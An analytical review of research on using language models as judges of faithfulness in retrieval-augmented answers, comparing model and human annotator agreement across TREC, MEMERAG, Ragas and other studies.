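*The LLM Effect* (2024) tested this kind of deference in a different task, assigning topics to transcripts. Expert annotators agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that model suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a subjective task, but left open whether experts would resist them better. The earlier result suggests that expertise isn't enough to prevent this influence.

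Some of the changes at TREC may have been improvements, since annotators who see a grade can look again and find a line they had missed. A study could separate these corrections from uncritical acceptance by showing annotators some deliberately wrong grades and counting how many they accept.

### A second annotator sides with GPT-4o

Thakur and colleagues had an independent annotator grade, from scratch, 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST annotator had disagreed. They also had Llama 3.1 405B grade these sentences, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

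| How the first annotator had worked | Independent annotator agreed with GPT-4o | Independent annotator agreed with first annotator |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| With GPT-4o's grade shown | 52% | 37% |

Over all sentences in the from-scratch topics, the independent annotator would therefore have agreed with GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than with the first annotator (0.44 × 0.20). On 18% of the disputed sentences, the independent annotator chose the third grade, which neither GPT-4o nor the first annotator had given.

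In the table's bottom row, the independent annotator also agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases where people had seen its grade and still rejected it. This is the more surprising result, because those people should have been correcting GPT-4o's clearest mistakes.

Part of GPT-4o's lead comes from the fact that it and the independent annotator both tend to be generous. The independent annotator labeled half of the disputed sentences as fully supported, while the first annotators labeled 47% of them as having no support. Based on the breakdown above, someone who rated every disputed sentence as fully supported would have agreed with GPT-4o on 36% of them and with the first annotators on 24%. Generosity alone could therefore produce more than half of the 20-point lead.

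Llama agreed with GPT-4o even more. On the from-scratch topics, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the first annotator. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because two models given the same prompt can easily make the same mistakes. Both models chose partial support for about half of the disputed sentences.

### Errors in the human labels

Some of the human errors are hard to dispute. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages as 19, but the annotator chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that annotators sometimes missed a supporting line in the middle or at the end of a passage. Annotators also sometimes marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't mention it, perhaps because they already knew it was true.

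Other corrections are debatable. One answer called Swift's relationship with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner "controversial due to the age difference". The passage describes the relationship as possibly illegal in many states but doesn't mention a controversy. The researchers count GPT-4o's verdict of partial support as a mistake, though that verdict seems at least as defensible as full support.

Wrong labels are a problem in other collections too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples in benchmarks for checking claims against evidence. Model judges flagged suspicious examples, and five of the paper's authors confirmed them. This method saves people from checking every example, but it probably misses errors that the models would also make, so the corrected labels will tend to overstate a model judge's accuracy.

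The 56% at TREC is therefore the rate of agreement between two fallible raters, not GPT-4o's accuracy. Replacing the original labels with another annotator's verdicts doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because that annotator may simply have a looser standard of support. With several independent grades per sentence, researchers could at least tell careless mistakes from real differences of opinion.

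### The 2025 results

In the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST's annotators with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 17 topics. They don't report agreement on single sentences, but they print both sets of scores for 55 runs. For weighted recall (the average support over all sentences, counting uncited ones as zero), these scores give a tau of about 0.84 across all the runs and about 0.72 among the 20 that people scored highest. The figures for relevance that year were 0.92 and 0.81, although a group of models judged relevance and a single model judged support.

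GPT-OSS 120B scored all 55 runs higher than the annotators did, by 0.02 to 0.31. Because the gap varied between runs, the ranking changed. One run that the annotators scored at 0.48 got 0.79 from the model, which moved it from 17th place to 6th.

People and the model both ranked the same run highest for support, and the annotators scored it at 0.84. Its name, no-llm-refined, suggests that it assembled answers without a language model, presumably by copying text. It covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 runs that people checked for content. A system can score very well on support by repeating its sources, and a judge can easily confirm that the sources support such answers.

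### Better instructions for people and models

Annotators can agree on faithfulness much more often when the instructions settle the difficult cases. In *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), native speakers labelled answers in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, sentence by sentence. In a pilot with ten English answers, three annotators chose from a list of error types and agreed poorly. With a shorter list, agreement was still only 0.45 (Gwet's AC1).

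The researchers then introduced a flow chart so that all annotators answered the same questions in the same order. They also separated the main verdict from the type of error and let annotators label a sentence "hard to determine". Agreement on the main verdict rose to 0.81. In the final dataset it was 0.84 to 0.93, with kappas of 0.70 to 0.88, although these figures come from only 13 to 31 sentences per language. A larger set with five annotators and without the "hard to determine" option had an AC1 of 0.72 to 0.91.

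The flow chart may not fully explain the final figures, because the annotators also saw passages in which Llama 3 70B had highlighted possible evidence. Highlighting saves time, but it directs all of them to the same sentences, so they may agree partly because they overlook the same evidence.

Even with this help, annotators agreed less on the exact type of error, with an AC1 between 0.18 and 0.63. They agreed more on answer relevance than on faithfulness in every language, and Cruz Blandón and colleagues call relevance much less ambiguous. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, annotators had agreed slightly more on faithfulness.

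Adding the annotators' guidelines to the judge's prompt helped as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, rose from 59.7% to 71.6% for GPT-4o mini and from 66.7% to 72.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Guessing would give 50%. The prompt could probably be improved further, because one of its eight rules rejects answers that don't address the question, which is a matter of relevance, and the prompt doesn't include the question.

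### Faithfulness judged by newer models

The 2024 version of GPT-4o is well behind current models, and newer judges agree more closely with people. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) checked the Ragas faithfulness score with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with one expert's and 0.77 with the other's.

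How closely the judge agrees with an expert depends on the measure. When scores are classed only as above or below 0.5, the judge's kappa with the first expert is 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 between the experts. But the experts' scores were within 0.1 of each other on 80% of the answers, while the judge's score was within 0.1 of the first expert's on only 54%.

Levy and colleagues also found that judge models agreed only moderately. On 220 other examples, GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with those of Claude Opus 4.7. They then had two model annotators compare pairs of answers from 12 versions of a RAG system, mostly pairs with similar Ragas scores. The annotators called 79% of the pairs ties, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. With only 12 versions, that is compatible with no relationship. A faithfulness score can therefore separate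 good answers from bad ones without helping to choose between two similar systems.

Answer length also affects the score. In a test with 50 questions, one-sentence answers scored 0.82 on average and detailed ones 0.64. After adjusting for length, the detailed answers scored higher. A developer who compares a terse system with a verbose one may mostly be measuring answer length.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) used three recent judges to check 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. The judges read the videos' transcripts, titles and descriptions. The judges agreed with two human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

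Despite this high agreement, the judges differed widely on the study's main question. Depending on the subject, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found that 4% to 7% of claims lacked support, while GPT-5.2 found 12% to 19%. GPT-5.2 rejected most of these claims as overstated, meaning more certain or general than the source. The other two seldom used that label and mostly flagged details that weren't in the source. All three had the same instructions, so they apparently differed in how much exaggeration they allowed in a summary.

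### Checking a claim and choosing what matters

It is reasonable to expect faithfulness to be easier to judge than context relevance, because it leaves less room for reasonable disagreement. To check "The library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays", a judge needs only the claim and the context. To choose the relevant sentences, the judge must also decide what the resident wants to know, how much explanation they need and which facts they already have. Two sensible people can answer those questions differently and both be right.

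*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Experts first chose which claims in a long answer to check, and their choices often differed from the judge model's. When the researchers fixed the 80 claims in advance, the experts' verdicts matched the model's more closely, with 75% agreement on whether a citation supported a claim. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 81%.

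Agreement is higher still when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether a verbatim quote supported a clinical claim, on a three-grade scale much like TREC's. Its kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, and the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.85. The sample of 70 pairs had many clear cases of each grade, which raises kappa, and the model was newer than GPT-4o. But the gap from TREC's 0.33 is large, and some of it must come from the judge having only a single quote to read. The judge was stricter than the annotators in all 14 of its disagreements with them, so model judges aren't always too generous.

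If this explanation is right, faithfulness should become harder to judge whenever the task stops being closed, as it does with partial support. "The library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays, so it is best to come early" contains a fact and some advice. One annotator may ignore the advice as harmless, while another may mark the sentence down because the passage doesn't recommend anything. They agree about what the passage contains but not about which parts of the sentence need support. Splitting the sentence into statements, as Ragas does, makes each check simpler, but someone must still decide what counts as a statement.

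Inference has a similar effect. The MEMERAG results for French show how accuracy depends on what the judge has to notice:

| Type of sentence | Sentences | GPT-4o mini correct | Llama 3.2 90B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported: close paraphrase | 182 | 93% | 97% |
| Supported: logical conclusion | 151 | 80% | 87% |
| Unsupported: adds new information | 81 | 68% | 33% |
| Unsupported: contradicts the context | 32 | 66% | 50% |
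| Unsupported: attributes something to the wrong source or subject | 20 | 35% | 20% |
| Unsupported: shifts the nuance | 30 | 27% | 17% |

Both models did best on paraphrases, where the judge only has to match the sentence to the text. They did somewhat worse when the sentence was inferred from the text, which may require combining several facts. They missed most shifts in nuance, such as changing "may" to "will", where the judge must decide how large a change is acceptable. GPT-5.2 and the other judges also differed on how much exaggeration to accept in a claim, so the difficulty remains with stronger models.

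The explanation doesn't fit context recall, which also checks given statements against a given text and so should be about as easy to judge as faithfulness. Levy and colleagues dropped the Ragas version of it because it was consistently unreliable with GPT-5.1. They don't explain what went wrong, so the cause could be the software or the prompt.

Rare errors pose a different difficulty, because a judge can miss the few bad claims even when each check is simple. In the ragR study, GPT-4o-mini caught only 4 of the 17 statements that both annotators had rejected. Even a much better judge raises many false alarms when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a judge that catches 80% of them but also rejects 5% of the supported claims will flag 40 unsupported claims and about 48 supported ones.

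Because unsupported claims are rare, it is also hard to count the ones a judge misses. In the video audit, one annotator found 46 unsupported claims among 101, and Gemini 3 Flash had rejected all 46. But the researchers drew about half of that sample from claims Gemini had rejected, so only 50 were claims it had accepted. Finding no errors among those 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among accepted claims. Since Gemini accepted around 95% of all the claims, it could have missed as many unsupported claims as it found. A developer who wants to know what a faithfulness judge misses should therefore have people read a large random sample of the claims it accepts.
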